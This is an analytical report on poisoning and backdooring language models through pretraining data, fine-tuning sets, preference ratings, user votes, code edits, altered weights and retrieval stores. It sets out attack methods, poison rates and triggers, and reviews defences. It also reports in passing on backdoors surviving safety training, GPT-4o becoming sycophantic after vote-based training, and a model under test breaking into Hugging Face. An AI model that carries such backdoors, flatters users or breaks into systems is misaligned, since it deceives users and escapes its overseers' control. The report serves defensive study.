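In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and Alyakin (2025) simulated an attack without a trigger by adding false medical text to the Pile, a popular public training corpus. According to the technology site TechSpot, they chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and had GPT-3.5 write convincing misinformation. In the first experiments, they replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one area. The models gave more harmful answers in that area and on other medical subjects.

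When the researchers reduced the misinformation to 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information, TechSpot reports. That figure means little without the error rate of a clean model, since small language models make many medical mistakes even without poisoned data. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes a more useful comparison from the study, in which harmful content increased by 4.8% after the researchers planted 2,000 articles among 100 billion tokens.

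The effect was modest, but the poison was cheap and hard to detect. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks, and neither instruction tuning nor changes to the prompt repaired them. By contrast, Graf and colleagues found that product preferences mostly disappeared after fine-tuning. The instruction tuning may not have covered the false medical claims, or the wider range of misinformation may have been harder to remove.

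Alber and colleagues estimate that the same attack on a Llama 2 model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles, which would cost less than $100 to generate. The estimate uses 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much text, which assumes that the attack depends on the poisoned share of the training data. If it depends more on the number of poisoned articles, as some backdoors do, 2,000 might be enough. The estimated cost covers only generating the articles. Publishing them where a crawler will find them and getting them through the filters could cost far more, and the experiment included neither step.

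The researchers' proposed defence checks the model's answers rather than its training data, comparing medical statements with a database of established relationships between drugs, diseases and other concepts. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team is based, reports that this caught 91.9% of harmful content in a simulation. It doesn't say how many correct answers were flagged, which a hospital would need to know before using the check.

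### Are larger models easier to poison?

The studies seem to disagree about this. Part of the reason is that they held different things constant as the models grew.

| Study | Planted behaviour | Held constant across sizes | Post-training | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* | Four different goals | Rate and amount of training text | Example answers, preferences | Stronger for leaked instructions; no clear trend for the others |
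| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | Count, while training text grew | None | Little change |
| Bouaziz and colleagues | Secret reply | Apparently the rate | None | Stronger |
| Hu and colleagues | Running a command | Rate and amount of training text | Example answers, preferences, reinforcement learning | Stronger |

Larger models learn more from each example, which helps the attacker. Souly and colleagues also gave larger models more clean text, which could dilute the poison, so the two effects may have cancelled out. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same text in their main experiment, which leaves only the effect of model size. The two results are therefore compatible. In *Winter Soldier*, the largest model trained on twice as much text as the others. At an equal poison rate, it would also have seen twice as much poison, which could account for some of the trend.

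The effect of model size also depends on the planted behaviour. Almost any model can produce gibberish, and at 0.1% the attack already worked nearly all the time, so its success rate could hardly be higher in larger models. Issuing a correct command in a new situation takes more skill, and a weak model may fail at it even if it has learned the association. In that case, part of the rise in attack success with model size reflects larger models' greater skill.

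Post-training can even reverse the trend. The larger models tested by Graf and colleagues lost more of their planted preferences in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues note that *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite, with backdoors surviving safety training more often in larger models. But Hubinger and colleagues put the backdoors in by fine-tuning the models directly, which takes much more access than posting on the web.

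Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but their own smaller runs are a reason for caution. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the success rate over 32 attempts was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. These figures don't disprove the trend, because each comes from one run and the amount of clean text also differed, but they do show how misleading a single run can be. Three model sizes, all at or below 4 billion parameters, are also a thin basis for predictions about a model hundreds of times larger.

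None of these experiments reproduced the whole training process of a commercial model. They left out midtraining, for example, and Hu and colleagues say its effect on poison is unknown. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* proposes that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own full-scale training runs, at several poison rates, and check which ones remain at the end.

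## Tampering with fine-tuning datasets and downloadable models

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining corpora, so an attacker needs far less poisoned data. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo with fewer than a hundred examples. An attacker can publish a fine-tuning dataset, which a developer then has to choose to train on, or a company has to let the attacker write part of one. Publishing a dataset this way doesn't depend on a crawler finding it or a web filter letting it through.

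Many developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can alter a copy and upload it, but the alteration matters only if somebody uses that copy.

### Altered data, altered weights and ordinary malware

Tampered files that a company downloads from a public repository can cause harm in different ways. In data poisoning, the file is a dataset with altered examples, and the company's model picks up the bad behaviour when the company trains it on them. If the file is a model with altered weights, the bad behaviour is already present, even if the company's own data is clean. If the file contains malware, the harm comes from code that runs on the company's computer, and the model itself may work normally.

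News reports often call all of these attacks "poisoning", but they require different checks. A company can read some or all of a dataset. It can scan a model file for malicious code, which is worth doing because researchers have often shared models in insecure formats such as pickle, where opening the file can run a program. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes such exploits as fairly common. But a scan for code won't find a backdoor in the weights, because a backdoored model doesn't run any malicious code, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains.

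### How few examples are enough

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) showed that about 100 poisoned examples could plant unwanted behaviour in a model trained to follow instructions. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the attack as succeeding almost every time with less than 1% of the examples poisoned.

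In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added only ten poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones, for a poison rate of about 1% by examples and 1.8% by tokens. Because the dataset was also small, the lower count isn't a tenfold improvement.

Their attack is meant to make the model mention something, such as a particular country, whenever a user asks for a certain kind of writing, such as a poem, without a special trigger phrase. The researchers fine-tuned 12 open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters and counted a success whenever the output contained the attacker's word. They tried 16 versions of the attack on each model, varying the type of word (a year, an animal, a place or a person's name), whether the attacker wanted one exact word or any word of that type, and whether each poisoned example contained the word once or five times.

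The abstract reports that 11 of the 12 models exceeded a 70% attack success rate, but this uses only the most successful of the 16 versions for each model. The average over all models and versions was 38.8%. On two other writing tasks, which gave the model more material to work from, the average was 22.0% and 12.3%. The higher figure is still relevant because an attacker could find a good version by testing on a public model, but it isn't typical.

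The ten poisoned poems contained only seven different years, but the models used 39 different years on average, and 82% of the years in their output had never appeared in the poison. The models had learned a rule, so a developer who searched the outputs for the seven original years would miss most of the effect. The models didn't generalize this way with people's names, and mostly repeated two or three they had seen.

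Ordinary testing would probably miss the attack. The poisoned models' scores on three standard benchmarks differed from those of the original models by one percentage point on average, and the attacker's words appeared in only 0.47% of answers to unrelated tasks.

Some features of the experiment made the attack easier, though. The clean examples all came from other tasks, so only the ten poisoned examples showed the model how to write a poem from a title. The attack might do much worse in a dataset with hundreds of ordinary poems. Sun and colleagues also describe the poisoned examples as indistinguishable from clean ones, but in the exact-word versions they put the target word in capitals, up to five times per poem, which anyone reading the poems would probably notice. One of the target words was "birds", which many poems contain anyway. The researchers checked that unaltered models never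 produced the target words on the unrelated tasks, but that check did not cover poems.

The training method mattered even more. Most of the results come from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged. Attacks had an average success rate of 43.1% with LoRA, compared with 4.7% with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. The researchers suggest that full fine-tuning dilutes the poison's signal. But they also used a learning rate ten times lower for full fine-tuning, which could also explain the gap, since Souly and colleagues had found that attacks needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates. In another test, training the models to predict the instructions as well as the answers cut the average success rate from 38.6% to 17.7%.

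In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used the emotional tone of a request as a backdoor trigger. They rewrote 364 instructions, 1% of the training set, in a tone such as anger and paired them with the attacker's chosen response. On their main models, all with about 7 billion parameters, the attack success rate was above 98.25%, and it stayed high after further training on clean data. The attacker can't alter users' requests but doesn't need to, since some users will be angry anyway. The disadvantage for the attacker is that an impatient tester could set off the backdoor by accident.

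### Poisoning two stages of post-training

Sanderson and colleagues tested whether a backdoor planted in the example answers survives preference training, using four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The fine-tuning set had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. The attack added a trigger phrase to some of those requests and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. Poison rates for this stage are shares of the 4,500 refusals, not of the whole set:

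2% × 4,500 = 90 examples, or about 0.4% of all 24,500

Those 90 examples were enough to make a model comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Preference training on clean data then reduced the rate to nearly zero in all four models.

The backdoor came back when the researchers also poisoned the preference data, by swapping the better and worse answers in some pairs that contained the trigger. These are the results for the smallest model, with direct preference optimization as the second stage:

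| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Attack success rate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | none | 0% |
| none | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| none | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues call this the "single-attacker illusion" because each attack supposedly looks negligible on its own. The fine-tuning attack does, but the preference attack reached 92.8% alone. The researchers also present 0.5% plus 1% as the same total budget as 1.5% of the preference pairs, but the percentages refer to different datasets, so the number of poisoned items isn't the same.

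The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, can appear even more resistant to poisoning than it is. Poisoning either 5% of the preference pairs used to train the scoring model or 2% of the refusals had almost no effect alone. Doing both brought the backdoor back in the larger models, though the smallest remained resistant.

All of these combined results assume one attacker who uses the same trigger in both datasets. The paper's introduction emphasises several separate attackers, but the attack was much weaker when the researchers tested that case on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They used a different trigger at each stage and had an unpoisoned scoring model rate the answers, with lower scores for more harmful answers. With direct preference optimization, the average score was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the fine-tuning attacker's trigger and −5.23 with the preference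 attacker's. Using both triggers gave about the same score as the preference trigger alone. Two attackers who poison the same model without coordinating therefore don't seem to help each other much. The stronger attack needs one person who can write to both datasets, or two people who agree on a trigger.

The combination also failed when the researchers ran clean direct preference optimization between the poisoned fine-tuning and the stage that used the poisoned scoring model. The clean stage suppressed most of the backdoor, and the last stage couldn't restore it.

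*Best-of-Venom* (2024) had already found a similar limit for an attack that made a model mention a chosen name favourably. If the attacker could poison only the fine-tuning data, the scoring model had to pick the poisoned answers more than 82.8% of the time for the attack to work. The paper suggests getting the data for the two stages from different sources, which would also make the attack by Sanderson and colleagues harder for any one supplier to carry out.

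### Publishing an altered model

An attacker who changes a model's weights directly needs no access to its training data. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Lazarus, a technique Microsoft researchers developed that requires no retraining and makes an agent carry out an attacker's command when a trigger appears. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), changing fewer than ten neurons (the small computing units that make up a model) can be enough, but advanced AI agents can detect such edits because they look abnormal.

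Attackers can also train a backdoor into a model. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes five open-weight models that a researcher fine-tuned to repair security flaws. They repair code from ordinary projects correctly. When the code comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they repair it but also insert a harmless line that prints a message. The trigger is the kernel's file paths and coding style, so defenders have no odd phrase to search for.

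In *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, Priyadarshini (2026) reports that security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear altered an open-weight model in about an hour for under $100. The figures are plausible, since each of Sun and colleagues' LoRA training runs took about 30 minutes on a single high-end graphics processor. But they cover only altering one's own copy of a model, which anyone with the weights may do, and not building a reputation that would make other people download the result, which could be by far the harder part.

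TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the same test, adds in its headline that larger models are more at risk. Sun and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting the same, but they found no significant relationship between model size and attack success in the 12 models they tested.

Coding agents are an obvious target because they can run commands as well as write text. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft study by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker's program runs on someone else's machine. A developer has to train a model on the dataset before it has any effect, but can use the checkpoint as it is. The possibility of such an attack does not show that anyone has adopted a poisoned file of either kind.

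### Four ways to get a file or an example adopted

Anyone can open an account on a site such as Hugging Face and publish a dataset or a model. Sun and colleagues assume that people then download it and train on it without checking. Anthropic's summary of its training data lists datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, which is good evidence that large developers use public repositories, but it doesn't show that they would use a new dataset from an unknown publisher. Download counts would be better evidence, although many people download datasets just to look at them.

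An attacker who contributes to a crowdsourced dataset benefits from the trust the dataset has already earned. Liu and colleagues assume this kind of access, or that of an outside data supplier, and say it matches real-world practice, but they don't measure whether it does. One contributor could manage their 364 poisoned instructions. It is less clear that the project would accept them, because a reviewer might well notice hundreds of angry requests with the attacker's chosen response attached. The most useful evidence would be how many submissions a project reviews and how many deliberately bad ones its reviewers catch.

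A malicious data contractor would have much less trouble getting bad examples adopted, because the company has already decided to use the contractor's work. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclose that they use outside workers for training data, so the opportunity exists, but this is not evidence that anyone has abused it. The two-stage attack would suit a contractor who both writes answers and compares them. A company could make that attack harder by giving the two jobs to different people. It could also measure its exposure by planting bad examples and checking whether reviewers remove them.

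An attacker who takes over a trusted account can reach its existing users. This is the best documented kind of access, though the evidence comes from software packages. In June 2026, a worm (malware that spreads by itself) called Miasma infected 32 packages under a Red Hat name, affecting more than 90 versions. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, the attackers hijacked the credentials that an automated system used to publish the packages, so the malicious versions carried supply-chain integrity signatures. The signatures correctly showed that the packages came through the right publishing system, so checking them would not have revealed the tampering.

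The worm later reached dozens of Microsoft's repositories on GitHub. A small number of customers may have downloaded affected content, according to a statement quoted in Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials*. In November 2026, two malicious releases of Microsoft's agent-framework package appeared on PyPI, the main public index of Python software. They stole login credentials for Microsoft's cloud and development services when Python started, as Kovacs (2026) describes in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*. The releases contained ordinary malware and involved no altered training data, although the headline uses the word "poisoned".

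These incidents show that attackers can publish under trusted names and reach real users. Someone with the same access to a dataset publisher's account could replace a dataset, but these incidents are not examples of that. In 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts datasets. Hugging Face's chief executive called the break-in "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*. The break-in is not an example of dataset tampering either, though it makes such tampering easier to imagine. To show that tampering happened, investigators would have to find changed files and identify who had trained on them.

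Customers of fine-tuning services need none of these routes, because they control their own training data.

### Do developers check what they train on?

Developers control their post-training data, He and colleagues argue, and this is a strong objection to attacks that assume a stranger can slip examples into a leading company's private dataset. Reading 1,000 example answers is also more practical than reading billions of web pages.

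The objection is weaker for smaller developers and for public data. Researchers who study these attacks rely on public datasets. Sanderson and colleagues built their fine-tuning set from a public set of harmful requests and Alpaca, a popular collection of instructions and answers. They took their preference pairs from Anthropic's published data. Liu and colleagues also used Alpaca. These choices suggest that a few well-known datasets reach many models, although academic habits don't prove anything about commercial ones. If so, an attacker would gain much more by taking over the account that publishes one of those datasets than by uploading a new one.

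Vetting also depends on what reviewers look for. Sanderson and colleagues' poison consists of harmful answers to harmful requests, so a developer who screens for unsafe content should catch much of it. A poem that mentions a year contains nothing unsafe, so a reviewer would have to notice the repeated mention of years across poems. This is easier in a set of ten poems that all mention years than in one where most of the poems are clean. Sun and colleagues leave evaluating defences to future work, so their results don't show how often a reviewer or an automated filter would spot the poison.

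Once a developer has reviewed a dataset, a hash check can at least detect later changes, even if someone takes over the publisher's account. A hash check also works for a model, provided the hash comes from the model's original developer through a separate channel. It can't verify a variant that a stranger has fine-tuned, because that file is supposed to differ from the original.

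## Manipulating preference data and user ratings

Someone who rates answers has less control over training data than someone who writes them, because a rating can only encourage or discourage existing text. But far more people can rate answers. A contractor may compare thousands of pairs, and anyone with a chatbot account can press a thumbs-up button.

### How a dishonest rating changes a model

The scoring model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, known as a reward model, learns to predict which of two answers a rater will prefer:

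P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores two points more than answer B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 88%. Each time a rater prefers B, training raises B's score relative to A's, which later pushes the language model towards answers like B.

Direct preference optimization uses the same formula, but scores an answer by how much more likely the model has become to write it since this training began. A related method called KTO uses ratings of single answers, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, instead of pairs.

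Honest raters usually outvote a dishonest one. If 5% of ratings favour the worse of two kinds of answer, the reward model fits the data best when it scores the better kind about 2.9 points higher (the natural logarithm of 95 ÷ 5). But an attacker can limit dishonest ratings to prompts that contain a trigger, or to a subject nobody else asks about. All the ratings on those prompts are then dishonest, however small their share of the dataset.

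### An annotator who prefers harmful answers

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied an annotator who writes harmful requests containing a trigger and always marks the more harmful answer as better. The annotator wants the model to comply with any harmful request that contains the trigger. To simulate this, they added a trigger to some of Anthropic's published comparisons and swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

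The table shows how often a reward model with 7 billion parameters scored the harmless answer higher.

| Comparisons poisoned | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| none | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% (212) | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 5% (about 2,100) | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% (4,253) | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Poisoning 212 comparisons was enough to corrupt the reward model, and ordinary testing wouldn't have revealed the corruption. Corrupting the final chat model took about ten times as many poisoned comparisons. Rando and Tramèr trained chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the backdoor appeared in both only when they poisoned at least 5% of the comparisons.

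The table shows part of the reason for the gap. With 0.5% poison, the reward model favoured the harmful answer in 57.5% of triggered pairs, which is a weak signal to train on. The attacker also can't rate the chat model's answers during reinforcement learning, because the reward model rates them. The reward model can encourage harmful answers to triggered prompts only once the chat model produces some, and a small poison rate leaves few of those prompts. Rando and Tramèr suggest that another reason is that the method already has to tolerate disagreement among honest annotators.

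The attack can work below the 5% threshold. At 3%, it worked when reinforcement learning ran over the data twice, though less well, and it also worked when the poisoning was limited to requests about murder. These results assume that nobody checks the ratings and that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts for reinforcement learning. With fresh prompts, the trigger would never appear during reinforcement learning.

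The 5% threshold may be too low for some training set-ups. In their main runs, Rando and Tramèr also put the poisoned conversations into the earlier supervised fine-tuning data, although they report that the attack works without this. In tests by Sanderson and colleagues, the same 5% had almost no effect when the fine-tuning data was clean.

Rando and Tramèr say that poisoning 5% of the comparisons may be impractical. If all annotators did the same amount of work, a lone attacker would supply at least 5% only in a team of 20 or fewer. In a team of 200, one attacker would supply 0.5%, which in these experiments was enough to distort the reward model but not the language model trained with it.

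### The same attack on 22 models

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested how much such results depend on the model. They trained 22 open models with direct preference optimization after poisoning 3% of the comparisons. In each poisoned pair, they added a trigger to the prompt and had another model rewrite the preferred answer to mention a chosen name or topic. This attack needs more access than Rando and Tramèr's because the attacker also edits the answers.

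They measured success as the rise, in percentage points, in how often triggered answers mentioned the target, compared with a clean model. Averaged over four targets, it ranged from 0.7 to 81.9 points. These four models show how uneven the results were:

| Model | Tesla | Trump | Starbucks | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 47.0 | 22.5 | 0.8 |
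| Llama-3-8B | 5.6 | 86.1 | 14.3 | 64.1 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 64.8 | 82.9 | 97.5 | 82.3 |

Size didn't explain the differences. Larger models were generally easier to poison in the Qwen-2.5 family and harder in the Yi family.

A low score also doesn't show that a model is safe, because all the figures above come from one trigger, a short everyday sentence. When Fu and colleagues tried eight different triggers on Llama-3-8B with Tesla as the target, the result ranged from 5.1 to 96.6 points. Phrases that looked out of place tended to work best.

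The paper also concludes that even a tiny amount of poison can greatly change a model's behaviour, but its own equations don't support this. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, where *f* is the share of answers that mention the company and *r* is the poison rate, the fitted equation is:

log *f* = 143.37*r* − 7.41

With natural logarithms, this gives 0.06% of answers at a poison rate of 0%, 0.07% at 0.1%, and 4.5% at 3%. The effect is close to zero at low rates but grows quickly at high ones.

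*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) later adapted this method, using 10% poisoned pairs to make two models express a negative view of AI when a certain topic came up. The training increased this behaviour on new prompts. But the models' preference for the poisoned answers, measured by comparing probabilities, carried over only partly to the answers they wrote themselves.

### One user and a few hundred votes

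*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by an ordinary user, who can only send prompts and vote on the replies and doesn't have to be hired as an annotator. The user can't write the model's answers, so they ask the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then give the false one a thumbs-up. GPT-5 produced the false statement in 43% of 150 attempts, and the two smaller models used for training produced it in 47% and 68%.

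Nearly all the reported results come from Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with some checks on Qwen 2.5-7B. Hillel and colleagues didn't train GPT-5. Their standard training set had 2,000 ratings, of which 200 (10%) were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of general-purpose ratings. They trained the model on these ratings with KTO, without using a reward model.

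They first tested the trained model with multiple-choice questions:

| What the attacker planted | Chose the poisoned option before | Chose it after |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented animals | 5% | 51%, or 65% when the rated prompts also contained the target question |
| False financial news, such as a stock market crash | 34% | 80.7% |
| Code that skips a security check on a website's identity | not stated in the discussion of results | 53% |

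The results were much weaker when the model wrote its own answers to questions, as it does for real users. For invented facts and financial news, the model went back to its original answers in tests with up to 2,000 poisoned votes in a training set of 5,000. The planted content appeared only in preliminary runs with 5,000 poisoned votes, half of all the training data, and then in 16% of answers. The experiment therefore shows that votes can make a model identify a false claim as the preferred option, but a few hundred votes did not make it include the claim in its answers.

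For insecure code, by contrast, 60% of the model's own solutions left out the security check after only 200 poisoned votes. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to overwrite facts it has learned. That seems plausible, since public code examples often skip this check. They don't give the same model's rate before the attack when they discuss this result, so it is unclear how much the votes added. The 53% in the multiple-choice test means little, because guessing between two options would give 50%.

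The training method also mattered, although the paper describes the effects of direct preference optimization as comparable to those of KTO. On multiple-choice questions about the invented animals, the effect was at least 51% with KTO but 11% with direct preference optimization. On open questions, the effect with direct preference optimization was 5%.

### Does honest feedback dilute the votes?

Hillel and colleagues found that the number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share. When poisoned votes about financial news made up about 1% of the data (100 votes alongside 10,000 ordinary ratings), the model still chose the false option 73% of the time. They suggest that the ordinary ratings couldn't offset the poisoned votes because those ratings were about other topics.

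The experiment didn't include honest votes on the poisoned questions. Nobody else rates answers about an animal the attacker made up, but many people on a real service ask about the stock market, and they would presumably vote down answers reporting a crash that never happened. The attack therefore seems more likely to work on obscure subjects, where few honest votes would counter it, than on news that many people follow.

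A large service would also dilute the votes far more. If a provider trained on 10 million ratings (an invented figure), 200 votes would make up:

200 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.002%

That is about 500 times less than the 1% share in the experiment. If only the number of votes matters, 200 might still be enough, but if the share matters, the attacker would need about 100,000 to match the experiment. The sceptics have some theoretical support. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites an analysis in which an attacker who adds comparisons to a dataset may need a large number of them to mislead the training.

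### Editing a code completion instead of voting on it

Some coding tools learn from how programmers respond to suggestions, including how they correct them. *FDI* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2024) studied an attacker who uses such a tool normally but "corrects" its suggestions into bad code. Editing gives the attacker much more control than voting, because the edited code becomes a training example.

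They built a local system around a code model with 350 million parameters and fine-tuned it on five successive batches of simulated user feedback. In the last batch they poisoned 9 of 85,082 samples, about 0.01%. That was enough to plant each of three backdoors:

- suggesting an outdated encryption protocol, in 68.6% of triggered completions
- showing an advertisement for another software library, in 20.5%
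- installing a package with a misspelled name, in 28.7%

With 1% of the data poisoned, all three exceeded 99%. These results are much stronger than those of Hillel and colleagues for invented facts, and they required far fewer items. The two studies used different models and training methods, but the attacker's ability to edit the answer probably explains much of the difference.

The backdoors faded as the system learned from other users. When Sun, Du and colleagues poisoned 0.01% of only the first batch, two of the backdoors disappeared after one clean batch and the third after two. Poisoning the last batch as well brought them back. An attacker would therefore have to keep submitting bad edits, which gives the provider more chances to notice. When they poisoned 1%, the backdoors lasted much longer, and two of them still appeared in over 90% of triggered completions after four clean batches.

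To estimate the effort on a real service, the researchers assumed that every account contributes the same amount of feedback:

0.01% × 100,000 users who share data = 10 accounts

This attack requires few resources, but it relies on the provider training on users' edits and not excluding suspicious accounts. The system applied code quality rules similar to those used for public code datasets, but carefully written bad code passed them.

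Feedback can also affect a system that never trains on it. Sun, Du and colleagues rebuilt a tool that saves users' corrections and shows them to the model as examples for similar requests. The tool accepted 88 of their 94 malicious corrections. But only 0.6% to 8.8% of other users' test requests produced the intended harm, because the tool had to retrieve the malicious example and the model had to follow it.

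### Do providers train on ratings?

At least one developer, OpenAI, uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to teach its models, according to its article *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 2025). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. Training on user feedback may have contributed to this change. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

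The update had added a reward signal based on users' votes. In its early assessment, OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It also believes that the votes probably made the flattery worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

No attacker was involved in the episode. It is good evidence that ratings from ordinary users reached the training of a major product, which many claims about poisoning lack. But it does little to show that one person could change how that product behaves, because large numbers of users were honestly voting the same way, while an attacker with 200 votes would be voting for something other users were not.

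Hillel and colleagues trained the model directly on the poisoned votes, whereas OpenAI says it used votes as one of several reward signals in reinforcement learning, where the model writes new answers and receives scores for them. OpenAI's method is closer to the process in which Rando and Tramèr needed ten times more poison to change the final model than to corrupt the reward model. A false claim about an invented animal might also never appear in the new answers, in which case the reward signal could not reinforce it.

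Neither account explains whether OpenAI limits how many ratings it uses from one person, removes suspicious ratings, or checks the prompts that led to the rated responses. With a limit of ten ratings per user account, for example, an attacker who wanted 200 would need 20 accounts. The company also said it was changing how it collects and uses feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, so its current process may differ from the one in 2025.

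The episode is more worrying for what it shows about testing. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users who tried the update in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway. A trial that relies partly on users' votes is unlikely to reveal a problem that users like, and even less likely to reveal a change that affects only one obscure subject.

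All the attacks in this section are simulations on the researchers' own systems. Sun, Du and colleagues avoided commercial services for ethical reasons, and Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't evaluate the safeguards of those services. Neither study shows that an outsider can change a deployed model's answers by rating or editing them.

### Defences

A developer can make dishonest comparisons less useful by having one person write the prompt and another rate the answers. Rando and Tramèr mention this option, which the makers of the Anthropic dataset had not explored. An attacker would then have to write the trigger into a prompt and hope that a dishonest colleague rated it. This doesn't help with chatbot votes, where the user both writes the prompt and rates the answers, but a provider could ignore votes on prompts that dictate the possible answers.

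Filtering individual items has worked less well. Sun, Du and colleagues tried three existing detectors on their poisoned code. The most sensitive one caught up to 55% of the inserted malicious text, but almost everything it flagged was harmless, and it would have discarded 46% of clean data. They suggest judging whether accounts are trustworthy instead, though an attacker could buy or borrow accounts with a good history.

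Training methods designed to tolerate accidentally mislabelled pairs don't offer much protection either. Fu and colleagues tested one such version of direct preference optimization, and it reduced the average damage only from 30.0 to 28.6 points. A method called IPO, which is less prone to overfitting, did best, with average damage of 22.7 points.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, designed a defence specifically against deliberately swapped labels. It doesn't try to identify the dishonest ratings. For each pair, it calculates how much swapping the two answers could affect training:

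impact = *β* × the distance between the two answers

Here *β* is a training setting, and the distance is between lists of numbers that represent the answers. The impact is the same whichever answer the rater preferred, so a dishonest rater can't hide a pair by swapping its label. If the developer expects at most *K* swapped labels, the defence removes the *K* pairs with the greatest impact or gives them less weight. Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the remaining swaps can move the model.

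The proof covers only a simplified kind of model, although the researchers also ran preliminary tests on small, more realistic models. The developer has to guess *K* in advance, and removing pairs discards honest information even when nobody is attacking. The defence also assumes that the attacker only swaps labels. It was not designed for the user in *LLM Hypnosis*, who creates new prompts and gets the model to write the false answers.

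Sanderson and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards avoids the problem for tasks with checkable results, because there are no human preferences to falsify. But a program can't check whether users find an answer helpful, so developers still have a reason to collect ratings.

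## Altering what a model reads when it answers: search results, document stores and agent memory

Manipulated ratings have no effect until the provider trains on them. Altering text that a model reads only while answering can work the same day, but usually stops working once the text is taken down.

A system that answers from a retrieval store usually works like this:

1. The operator splits documents into passages and indexes them, storing the numbers that an embedder produces for each.
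2. When a user asks a question, the system scores each passage by how similar its numbers are to the question's.
3. The system fetches the *k* highest-scoring passages, often about five.
4. The language model reads those passages along with the question and writes an answer.

A planted text therefore has to get into the index, outscore nearly everything else there, and then change what the model writes. Chatbots that search the web go through similar steps, but a search engine ranks the pages, based partly on factors such as which other sites link to them.

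### Five passages in a store of millions

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested this on 100 factual questions from each of three public collections. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from fetched text.) For each question, they chose a wrong answer, had GPT-4 write five short passages supporting it, and added the passages to the store.

Their attacker can add text to the store and knows which question to target, but can't see the other documents or use the language model. In the white-box version, the attacker also has the retriever (the embedder and its scoring rule) and can tune the passages against it. In the black-box version, the attacker just makes each passage echo the question. These are the attack success rates with Google's PaLM 2, apparently with one answer per question:

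| Question collection | Passages in the store | Retriever unknown | Retriever known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 99% | 94% |
| MS-MARCO | 8.8 million | 91% | 90% |

Knowing the retriever made almost no difference, so the attacker doesn't need that access. Repeating the question in the passage mattered more. Passages that made the same false claims without repeating the question succeeded in 69%, 100% and 57% of cases. The attacker doesn't need the user's exact words, though. When the researchers had GPT-4 rephrase the questions, black-box success fell only to between 79% and 93%.

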